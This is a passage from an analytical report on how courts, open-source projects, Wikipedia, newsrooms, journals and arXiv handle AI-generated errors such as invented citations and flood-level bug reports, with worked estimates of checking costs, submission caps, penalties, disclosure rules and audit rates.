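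Lawyers who cite invented cases in court filings often pay little or nothing. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, found 587 US entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database in October 2026. Only 158 recorded a payment of more than a dollar. The median of those payments was $3,000, and some covered the other side's legal fees.

People without lawyers account for even more of the US entries, 885 of 1,492. They also make up 64% of the 100 confirmed, suspected or disputed UK entries in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, compiled by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026). A fine may not deter someone who doesn't know that a chatbot can invent a case.

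These people also have the least access to tools for checking. Liu and colleagues report that commercial legal databases in the United States can charge up to $100 per query. The official system for federal court records charges by the page, and free archives are incomplete. Canada has a free public database with nearly complete coverage since 2001, so a Canadian tribunal could tell a litigant that checking whether a case exists takes "a simple search".

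Gaps in the free archives also limit AI checkers. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old legal briefs and gave AI agents a free archive and web search. An agent using GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations but only 52.8% of wrong page references, because page numbers for many cases are available only in paid databases. The test also contained 132 genuine citations that a direct lookup in the archive could not find. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of these and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly two thirds, so someone who relied on the weaker model might delete a genuine citation.

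### False bug reports

At first, most AI-written reports of flaws in software projects were wrong. More recently, AI systems have found real flaws faster than people can fix them.

The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, ran a bug bounty that paid people for reporting genuine security flaws. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that only about 5% of the reports received that year had identified a real vulnerability. Three or four members of a seven-person team spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report.

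A person who submitted a false report risked very little. Suppose a bounty pays $1,000 and a model can write a plausible report in five minutes. If each report has a 1% chance of payment, the sender earns an average of $10 per report, or $120 an hour. For every report that earns the bounty, the project's volunteers spend time reviewing about 99 that don't.

Stenberg first asked people to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it, according to the Linux news site LWN. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only somewhat. In January 2026 the project received seven submissions in 16 hours, as ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* reports. Stenberg ended the payments that month.

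Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to a Swedish news report quoted by Tsai in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. A ban on AI use, even if it could be enforced, would have excluded those reports too.

### Real flaws that nobody has time to fix

In April 2026 Anthropic began using its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in software through Project Glasswing. Anthropic pays outside security firms to reproduce many of the findings before it reports them, so much of the checking no longer falls to volunteers. By 2 November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings from Anthropic's models and confirmed 94.2% as real, according to Anthropic (2026).

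But accurate reports can create more work than false ones. The next table is based on assumed times of three hours to check each report and eight hours to fix each real flaw.

| Real flaws in 100 reports | Hours spent checking | Hours spent fixing | Checking hours per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 40 | 60 |
| 94 | 300 | 752 | 3.2 |

The team in the first row spends most of its time on claims that turn out to be false, so better reports would solve its problem. Almost all the reports in the second row are true, and that project needs more people to act on them.

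Anthropic's public ledger of these findings shows that fixes lag far behind reports. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic's own summary of 2 November lists 629 patched out of 5,087 reported. The counts may differ because the ledger keeps the details of a flaw secret for a period. By either count, maintainers had fixed no more than about one in eight of the reported flaws.

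The gap between reported and patched flaws is widening. According to a post on the security site Openwall (2026), Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by May, of which 97 had been patched. Over the next five months or so, reports arrived at about 650 a month and patches at about 100. Some of the newer reports need more time to be patched. Human review is also limiting the number of reports, since the outside firms had examined only about a sixth of the 37,966 candidate flaws by November.

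VulnCheck doubts that the reports are as accurate as Anthropic's figures suggest. In an earlier count, it found more withdrawn or duplicate findings in the ledger than fixed ones. It also cites curl, where three of five reported flaws were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a confirmed vulnerability. Five reports are too few for a reliable rate, but the criticism about duplicates has merit. Anthropic counts a real bug as valid even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. In November, Anthropic also lowered its totals after finding many duplicates among its own reports (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

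Maintainers therefore still have to check whether a report is new and whether the flaw matters in practice. More than half of the reports also reached them without an outside firm's check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Companies with paid engineers can respond faster. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, according to an early Anthropic update on the programme. In volunteer projects, people handle these reports in their spare time, and users remain exposed until a fix arrives.

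### Wikipedia's quick deletion rule

Wikipedia's volunteers also have far more text than they have time to check. Deleting an article normally involves a public discussion that lasts about a week, even when the page took someone a minute to generate. In August 2025 the English-language edition adopted a rule that lets administrators delete some AI-written pages without this discussion.

The rule covers pages that only a language model could plausibly have written and that any reasonable human review would have stopped. A page must show at least one of three signs: text meant for the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article"; references that don't exist; or citations that make no sense, such as a paper about beetles in an article on computer science.

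A volunteer who finds one of these signs tags the page, and an administrator checks the tag before deleting anything. Many of the checks take seconds. For example, the last digit of a modern book number (ISBN) is chosen so that the 13 digits, multiplied alternately by 1 and 3, add up to a multiple of 10. A random number fails this test nine times out of ten, so a volunteer can often reject an invented book without searching for it. But a single failure could be a typing mistake, so the administrator has to use some judgment.

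Volunteers also maintain a guide to the typical style of AI writing, but style alone isn't enough for quick deletion. This rule protects people who happen to write like a chatbot. It also means that a fluent article with real but misused sources has to go through the slower deletion process unless an editor is willing to repair it.

*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), by Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, found that detectors flagged over 5% of English articles created in August 2024 as AI-written, at settings that wrongly flagged 1% of older articles. The flagged articles tended to be of lower quality, and many were promotional. The study predates the rule, and because it measured authorship, it can't show how many false claims volunteers catch. It helps that volunteers can delete an article without disproving it. If the subject is worthwhile, someone can write a better article.

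### Reports and news stories

Newsrooms, consultancies and governments are supposed to check a text before they publish it. In the best-known failures, outsiders found the errors afterwards.

In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report on the welfare compliance system to the Australian government, under a contract worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford that he had never heard of. The book didn't exist, and neither did several other sources or a quotation attributed to a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a language model, and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. It maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected, though the client had also paid for the evidence behind them.

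The US government's 2025 report on children's health had similar faults. Reporters at the news site NOTUS looked up its more than 500 references and found seven that didn't exist. They also contacted some of the listed authors, including the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who said she had not written the paper on adolescent anxiety that the report attributed to her. The White House blamed formatting problems and replaced the report. The Washington Post then found traces of OpenAI's software in some of the web addresses, which is strong evidence that someone had used it to compile references.

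An author like Keyes can check such a reference with almost no effort, because she knows what she has written. People can check quotations attributed to them just as easily. Earlier in 2026, the technology reporter Benj Edwards lost his job after publishing made-up quotes in a story about a rogue AI agent, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026). Scott Shambaugh, the software developer he had misquoted, pointed out that he had never said those things.

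This kind of check works only after publication, and only if the right person sees the text. If the expert quoted is invented, someone else has to notice. A post on the blog Techdirt describes how the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found in June 2026 that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five invented EFF staff members over two months. Most readers could not have recognised the names as false, as the group did.

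Axios points out that an editor who checks every quotation and reference before publication may use up the time the model saved. A refund or a dismissal penalizes the people responsible, but only after readers have relied on the text. We can't tell from these cases how often such errors occur, because people write only about the texts in which somebody found one.

### Who has a reason to look?

The settings that catch errors early have readers who benefit from finding them. In court, a lawyer who exposes an invented case can damage the other side's argument and credibility. A consultancy's client may have no motive to look for errors, especially if it likes the conclusions. Axios also mentions a March 2026 study in which service workers neglected to check AI output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

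Checkers also cope better when they can act without disproving the whole text. A judge can disregard a brief that cites invented cases, and a Wikipedia administrator can delete an article because of its references. An outside security firm that can't reproduce a reported flaw doesn't have to refute every sentence of the report. In each case, whoever wants others to rely on the text has to supply something checkers can test.

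Opposing lawyers' greatest advantage over other checkers is probably in finding what a brief leaves out. A lawyer looking for weaknesses has a strong reason to read a cited decision in full and find the paragraph that the other side omitted.

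## Which measures change the balance?

Journals, conferences and preprint servers seldom have anyone who, like an opposing lawyer, has a reason to look for errors. They have tried limiting submissions, penalising careless authors, requiring disclosure and adding automated help. A good measure would stop unreliable papers, place little burden on careful authors and be hard to evade. Most of these measures are too new for anyone to know how well they work.

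### Limiting how much people submit

On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting everyone to two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time, Gault (2026) reports for the news site 404 Media. Moderators had previously decided for themselves whom to slow down. Boboris describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI.

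Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, gives fairness as a reason. He says a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers, and other people's papers can wait days or weeks as a result. arXiv has about 300 volunteer moderators (Cutts, 2026, *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*), so the September submissions came to about 135 per moderator.

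The cap may have slowed the growth in submissions, even though they rose to a record 42,152 in October, as Times Higher Education reports. Monthly submissions first passed 30,000 in March and were about a third higher by September, growing by roughly 5% a month. The daily rate rose by only about 1% in October, but one month is too little to tell whether the cap slowed the growth.

The cap can only affect people who would have submitted more than two papers. If 30,000 people submit one paper each in a month and 2,000 people submit five each, the total is 40,000. A cap of two cuts it to 34,000. But arXiv counts a paper only against the person who submits it, so if each of the 2,000 has a co-author who can submit two more, the total falls only to 38,000. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit this way.

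Avasthi (2026) makes the fullest case against the cap. She points out that paper mills can rotate submitters too, while the cap holds up a lab that finishes three papers after two years of work, or a student posting thesis chapters. Rejected papers count towards the cap, so a moderator's mistake uses up half an author's monthly allowance. Avasthi thinks arXiv should act against the few authors who cause the problem. That would be fairer, but identifying them would take up moderators' time, which arXiv is trying to save. Most honest authors lose little by waiting a few weeks, unless they face a conference deadline.

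The public administration journal JPART (2026) has a cap that is harder to evade. It received 45 to 50 submissions a month in autumn 2023 and 119 in April 2026. Under a pilot that began in July, each author can submit three papers a year, and none after two desk rejections (both limits are one higher in 2026). A paper counts against every listed author, so coauthors can't avoid the cap by taking turns submitting. But a professor who works with four students can join only three of their papers, and may be tempted to leave their own name off the fourth. Authors who reach the limit can also submit elsewhere, which moves the work to another journal. The editors acknowledge that the cap has drawbacks and will review it in June 2027.

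Since January 2026, arXiv has required new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. Previously, an academic email address was enough. Submissions have kept growing, perhaps because established authors, whom the rule doesn't affect, are also writing more papers. The rule is hardest on researchers who don't know anyone in their field.

Submission fees, which many economics and finance journals already charge, discourage authors from submitting papers that are unlikely to be accepted, without anyone having to read them. Suppose publication is worth $2,000 to an author. A paper with a 2% chance of acceptance is worth submitting if submission is free, but not if the fee is $50, because the expected gain is $40. A paper with a 30% chance has an expected gain of $600, so its author will still pay. However, a $50 fee is a much greater burden for a researcher in a poor country than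 for a wealthy lab, and paper mills can pass it on to their customers.

### Penalising careless errors

ACL rejected more than 100 accepted papers for citing nonexistent works, regardless of whether a person or a model had invented the references, so the organisers didn't need to establish who wrote the text. Affected authors had to resubmit through the normal process, and some may already have made travel plans.

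The check came late because the organisers ran their software only once the papers no longer had to be anonymous, after reviewers had done their work. At three reviews per paper and four hours per review, 100 rejected papers would have taken 1,200 hours to review. Checking references at submission would save much of that time, provided the software kept the manuscripts confidential.

Authors can avoid this penalty by running a reference checker themselves, which is partly what the organisers want.

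arXiv penalises authors as well as rejecting their papers. In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for anyone who submits a paper with "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Examples include invented references and leftover comments from a chatbot. Dietterich's justification was that nothing in such a paper can be trusted. That overstates what a false reference shows, but it is reasonable for moderators not to spend more time on authors who haven't read their own text.

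The original announcement required banned authors to have all later papers accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference before posting them on arXiv. By July the rule was milder. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that only some suspended authors would have to do this, typically for three papers.

arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed. This gives them a reason to check one another's work, but it can also punish someone who trusted a colleague with the references. For collaborations with thousands of members, arXiv leaves it to the group to find and punish the person responsible.

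Enforcement may be the biggest problem. arXiv relies on detection software and readers' complaints, and Sigurðsson says such software soon goes out of date as models change and users adapt. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, says that thousands of arXiv papers a year may contain invented references, and that staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If there were 5,000 cases a year taking half an hour each, and a fifth led to appeals taking two hours each, the work would take 4,500 hours, or two to three full-time jobs. Richardson warns that if arXiv saves time by punishing only a few authors, the rest will have little reason to change.

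### How many papers would a journal have to audit?

A journal can deter carelessness without checking every paper. Suppose an author would need four hours to check all the references in a manuscript. If the author skips this, there is a 20% chance that the paper contains an invented reference, and an audit would find it 90% of the time. The author considers the penalty for being caught as bad as losing 200 hours of work.

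A careless author who is audited can expect to lose 0.2 × 0.9 × 200 = 36 hours. Skipping the check saves only four, so checking is the better choice if the journal audits more than 4 ÷ 36, or 11%, of its papers. The general formula is:

share to audit = time saved by not checking ÷ (chance of an error × chance that the audit finds it × chance that a penalty follows × size of the penalty)

The example assumes that a penalty always follows. The next table varies the size of the penalty and the chance of an error.

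| Penalty, in hours of lost work | Share to audit if 20% of careless papers have an invented reference | Share to audit if 5% do |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44% | More than 100% |
| 200 | 11% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 9% |

As models invent fewer references, audits become a weaker deterrent, because careless papers are less likely to contain an invented reference. In the top right cell, even auditing every paper would not make checking worthwhile for a selfish author. The formula also supports Richardson's warning. If a journal punished only one in ten of the authors it caught, a penalty of 200 hours would not be enough, even if it audited every paper and 20% of careless papers had an invented reference.

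Larger penalties reduce the number of audits needed, but they also make a false accusation more harmful. Editors may also hesitate to impose large penalties for what could be an honest mistake.

Software can already search every paper for invented references with little effort, so random audits are more useful for slower checks, such as whether the cited works support the claims. Suppose an author needs 20 hours to check this, half of careless papers contain a serious misquotation, and a six-hour audit finds it 60% of the time. If the penalty is equivalent to 200 hours of the author's work, the journal would have to audit a third of its papers to make checking worthwhile for authors. For 1,000 papers a year, that is about 2,000 hours of work, compared with 6,000 for auditing every paper, but it is still a lot for a journal run by volunteers.

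### Requiring authors to disclose AI use

Disclosure rules are easy for journals to adopt, but few authors seem to follow them. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025; published in PNAS in February 2026) examined 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. By January 2025 about 70% of the journals had an AI policy. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI use and two allowed it without requiring disclosure.

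Using word patterns in abstracts, He and Bu estimated how much of the text was AI-written. That share grew at about the same rate in journals with and without an AI policy. But most of the policies weren't meant to reduce AI use, since nearly all the journals that required disclosure allowed AI help with writing and editing. The researchers also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, and some policies may have been too recent to affect the papers in the study.

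The results on disclosure itself are worse. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed AI help with writing in their methods or acknowledgments. The rate rose to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, but He and Bu estimate that about 40 papers in that quarter showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

This ratio probably overstates how many authors broke the rules. Some journals ask authors to disclose AI use in a cover letter or submission form, which wasn't available to the study. The method also can't distinguish light editing, which some policies exempt, from drafting. But even if three quarters of the papers with signs of AI use needed no public statement, only about one in ten of the rest included one.

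He and Bu suggest that the policies may be encouraging some authors to be open, but their data give little support for this. Two thirds of the papers with disclosures appeared in journals with a policy, and about 70% of the journals had one, so disclosure doesn't seem to have been more common there. With only 76 papers, however, a small effect could easily go unnoticed.

Clearer rules might help. In Bradford's article in *The Scientist*, Glynn, a critic of the study, argues that publishers should drop exemptions for "light editing" because nobody knows where it ends. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) points out that publishers treat disclosure as simple reporting, although authors find disclosure statements hard to write and worry about how readers will see their AI use. A tick-box is easier to fill in than a written statement, but it gives a checker almost no information.

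Some conference organisers have concluded that disclosure is more realistic than a ban. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, prohibited AI-generated text in 2026. For 2027 it will allow such text if authors disclose substantive uses and take full responsibility for the work (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*). Honest authors will then be able to use a helpful tool without breaking the rules. But authors can still hide their AI use, and disclosing it doesn't ensure that the work is free of mistakes.

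### Screening papers before human review

Conferences can also save reviewers' time by rejecting more papers early. CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, received 5,014 complete submissions for 2025 and 6,730 for 2026. For 2026 it added assisted desk rejection, which let senior organisers reject papers on four additional grounds, as CHI 2026 (2025) explains.

For the next conference, CHI 2027, the organisers planned to use software in this step. Under the published process, an automated tool assesses each paper's originality, correctness, novelty, importance and clarity, and whether the evidence or argument supports the claims. An associate chair, the researcher who oversees a paper's review, reads the tool's report and decides whether the paper has a realistic path to acceptance.

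Some researchers were uneasy about the plan. Crichton (2026) understood it as a way to reject 40% to 50% of submissions using AI summaries. Echtler (2026) asked the organisers to publish the rubric or prompt and name the model. Publishing the prompt would let authors judge whether it treats their kind of research fairly, but it would also help them tailor their papers to the model.

The organisers answered such concerns in *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which describes four tools. The tools check that submissions are complete, match papers with reviewers, support ordinary desk rejections and produce the rubric report. People make every decision to accept or reject a paper. The document lists the rubric report as not used in peer review, so at most it affects which papers reach reviewers.

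Cox and colleagues argue that critics should compare these tools with human review as it is, including the errors reviewers miss. They also accept that a human in the loop is not enough alone, and that organisers must be clear about what the software produces and what happens when a person disagrees with it.

This division of labour works well when a person can quickly confirm what the software finds. An organiser can easily check whether a required form is missing, but a claim that a paper lacks novelty is much harder to confirm without reading the paper, which is the work the software is supposed to save. A busy associate chair might follow a wrong report, as experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions, and unconventional research could suffer most.

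A conference could estimate how many good papers its screening loses by secretly sending a small random sample of the rejected papers to full review. Suppose it rejected 3,000 papers at this stage and sampled 150 of them. If reviewers accepted six of the 150, the screening would be losing about 120 good papers, or 4% of those it rejected. The organisers could then weigh that loss against the reviewing time saved, which would be up to 36,000 hours if each paper needed three reviews of four hours each.

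Conferences can also try to get more work from the reviewers they have. CHI 2027 will desk-reject a paper if the reviewer declared for it doesn't do the job. This should produce more reviews, but not necessarily careful ones.

Paying reviewers might attract qualified people who now decline to review. At $200 per review and ICLR's ratio of 3.9 reviews per paper, this would cost $780 per paper, or nearly $47 million for 60,000 papers. A journal with a few hundred submissions could more easily afford it. But if the number of experts stays the same, some who accept the money will have less time for journals that don't pay.

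### Making papers cheaper to check

Authors can also do more of the work that each reader would otherwise have to repeat. One simple requirement would be to quote the supporting passage for each citation. Suppose a paper has 60 cited claims, and three reviewers each spend four minutes checking every claim, for a total of 12 hours. With the passages supplied, each check might take one minute, reducing the total to three hours. If the author spent a minute copying each passage while writing, that would add one hour of work.

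If authors had to quote a supporting sentence from each source they cite, software could check that the sentence appears in the source, at least when a copy is freely available. An author who had invented the source or never opened it would struggle to supply a genuine quotation. Dishonest authors could still choose a sentence that looks supportive out of context, and a reviewer would have to read more of the source to notice.

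Avasthi proposes something similar for whole studies. Real research produces raw data, code, instrument output and earlier drafts, which honest authors can attach with little effort. She would let papers with these records through quickly and hold the others for a closer look. Machines could check whether the statistics and figures follow from the data. She argues that faking convincing records for many papers would be much harder than faking the prose.

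The evidence for requiring researchers to share their data, code and logs is encouraging but limited. Code and logs helped Lee and colleagues' AI judge find mismatches quickly, but a model can also generate a false dataset and analysis code that matches it perfectly. An auditor might then have to contact the laboratory or ask for the original instrument files. The requirement would also be unfair to people who can't share their data, such as doctors with confidential patient records, unless a trusted third party could inspect the data for the journal.

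Authors could also enter their main claims in fixed fields that software can check against the paper and its code. An entry for a drug trial might record that blood pressure fell by an average of 5.2 points among 312 patients, and name the table and script that produced the result. If the abstract gave 5.8 points or the script used only 280 patients, the software would report the mismatch. Reviewers would still have to judge whether the trial was well designed, but they would have more time to do so.

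### Should the rewards change instead?

Many critics think that caps and penalties treat a symptom. Researchers need publications to get jobs, promotions and grants, so they will use any tool that helps them produce more. Cutts argues that publication is not the same as scientific progress, so slowing publication may do science some good. Richardson notes that in computer science and AI, just having a complete paper on arXiv can now bring status. Gartenberg and colleagues' comparison of business schools suggests that pressure to publish drives some of the growth in submissions.

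Employers and funders could judge people on a few papers instead of a long list. If a hiring committee considers only an applicant's five best papers, a weak sixth paper adds nothing, and the applicant would do better to spend the time checking the other five. This would reduce the motive for submitting weak papers anywhere, whereas a cap on submissions at one journal may only send them to another.

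But somebody would have to read each applicant's five papers. At an hour per paper, 100 applicants would take 500 hours, and a committee that wanted to avoid that work might go back to counting publications or relying on famous journals. Shortlisting ten applicants first would cut the reading to 50 hours, but the committee would still need a quick way to choose the ten.

Avasthi also thinks arXiv is protecting an outdated system, but she wants researchers to share more. In her view, a single figure with its data, a failed experiment or a small improvement to a method can be worth posting long before a paper is finished. This is compatible with hiring researchers on the basis of a few papers, because they could post small results without expecting career credit for each one. Someone would still have to decide which of those results other people can rely on.

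Journals and preprint servers can't make these changes alone, because universities and funders decide what to reward. A university that stops counting papers while its rivals continue may fall in rankings based on publication numbers. The reviewers who signed the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* decline papers that seem to be mostly AI-written, hoping to push journals and conferences to find better ways to establish, before review, that authors stand behind their work. They don't regard judging papers by their prose as a long-term solution.
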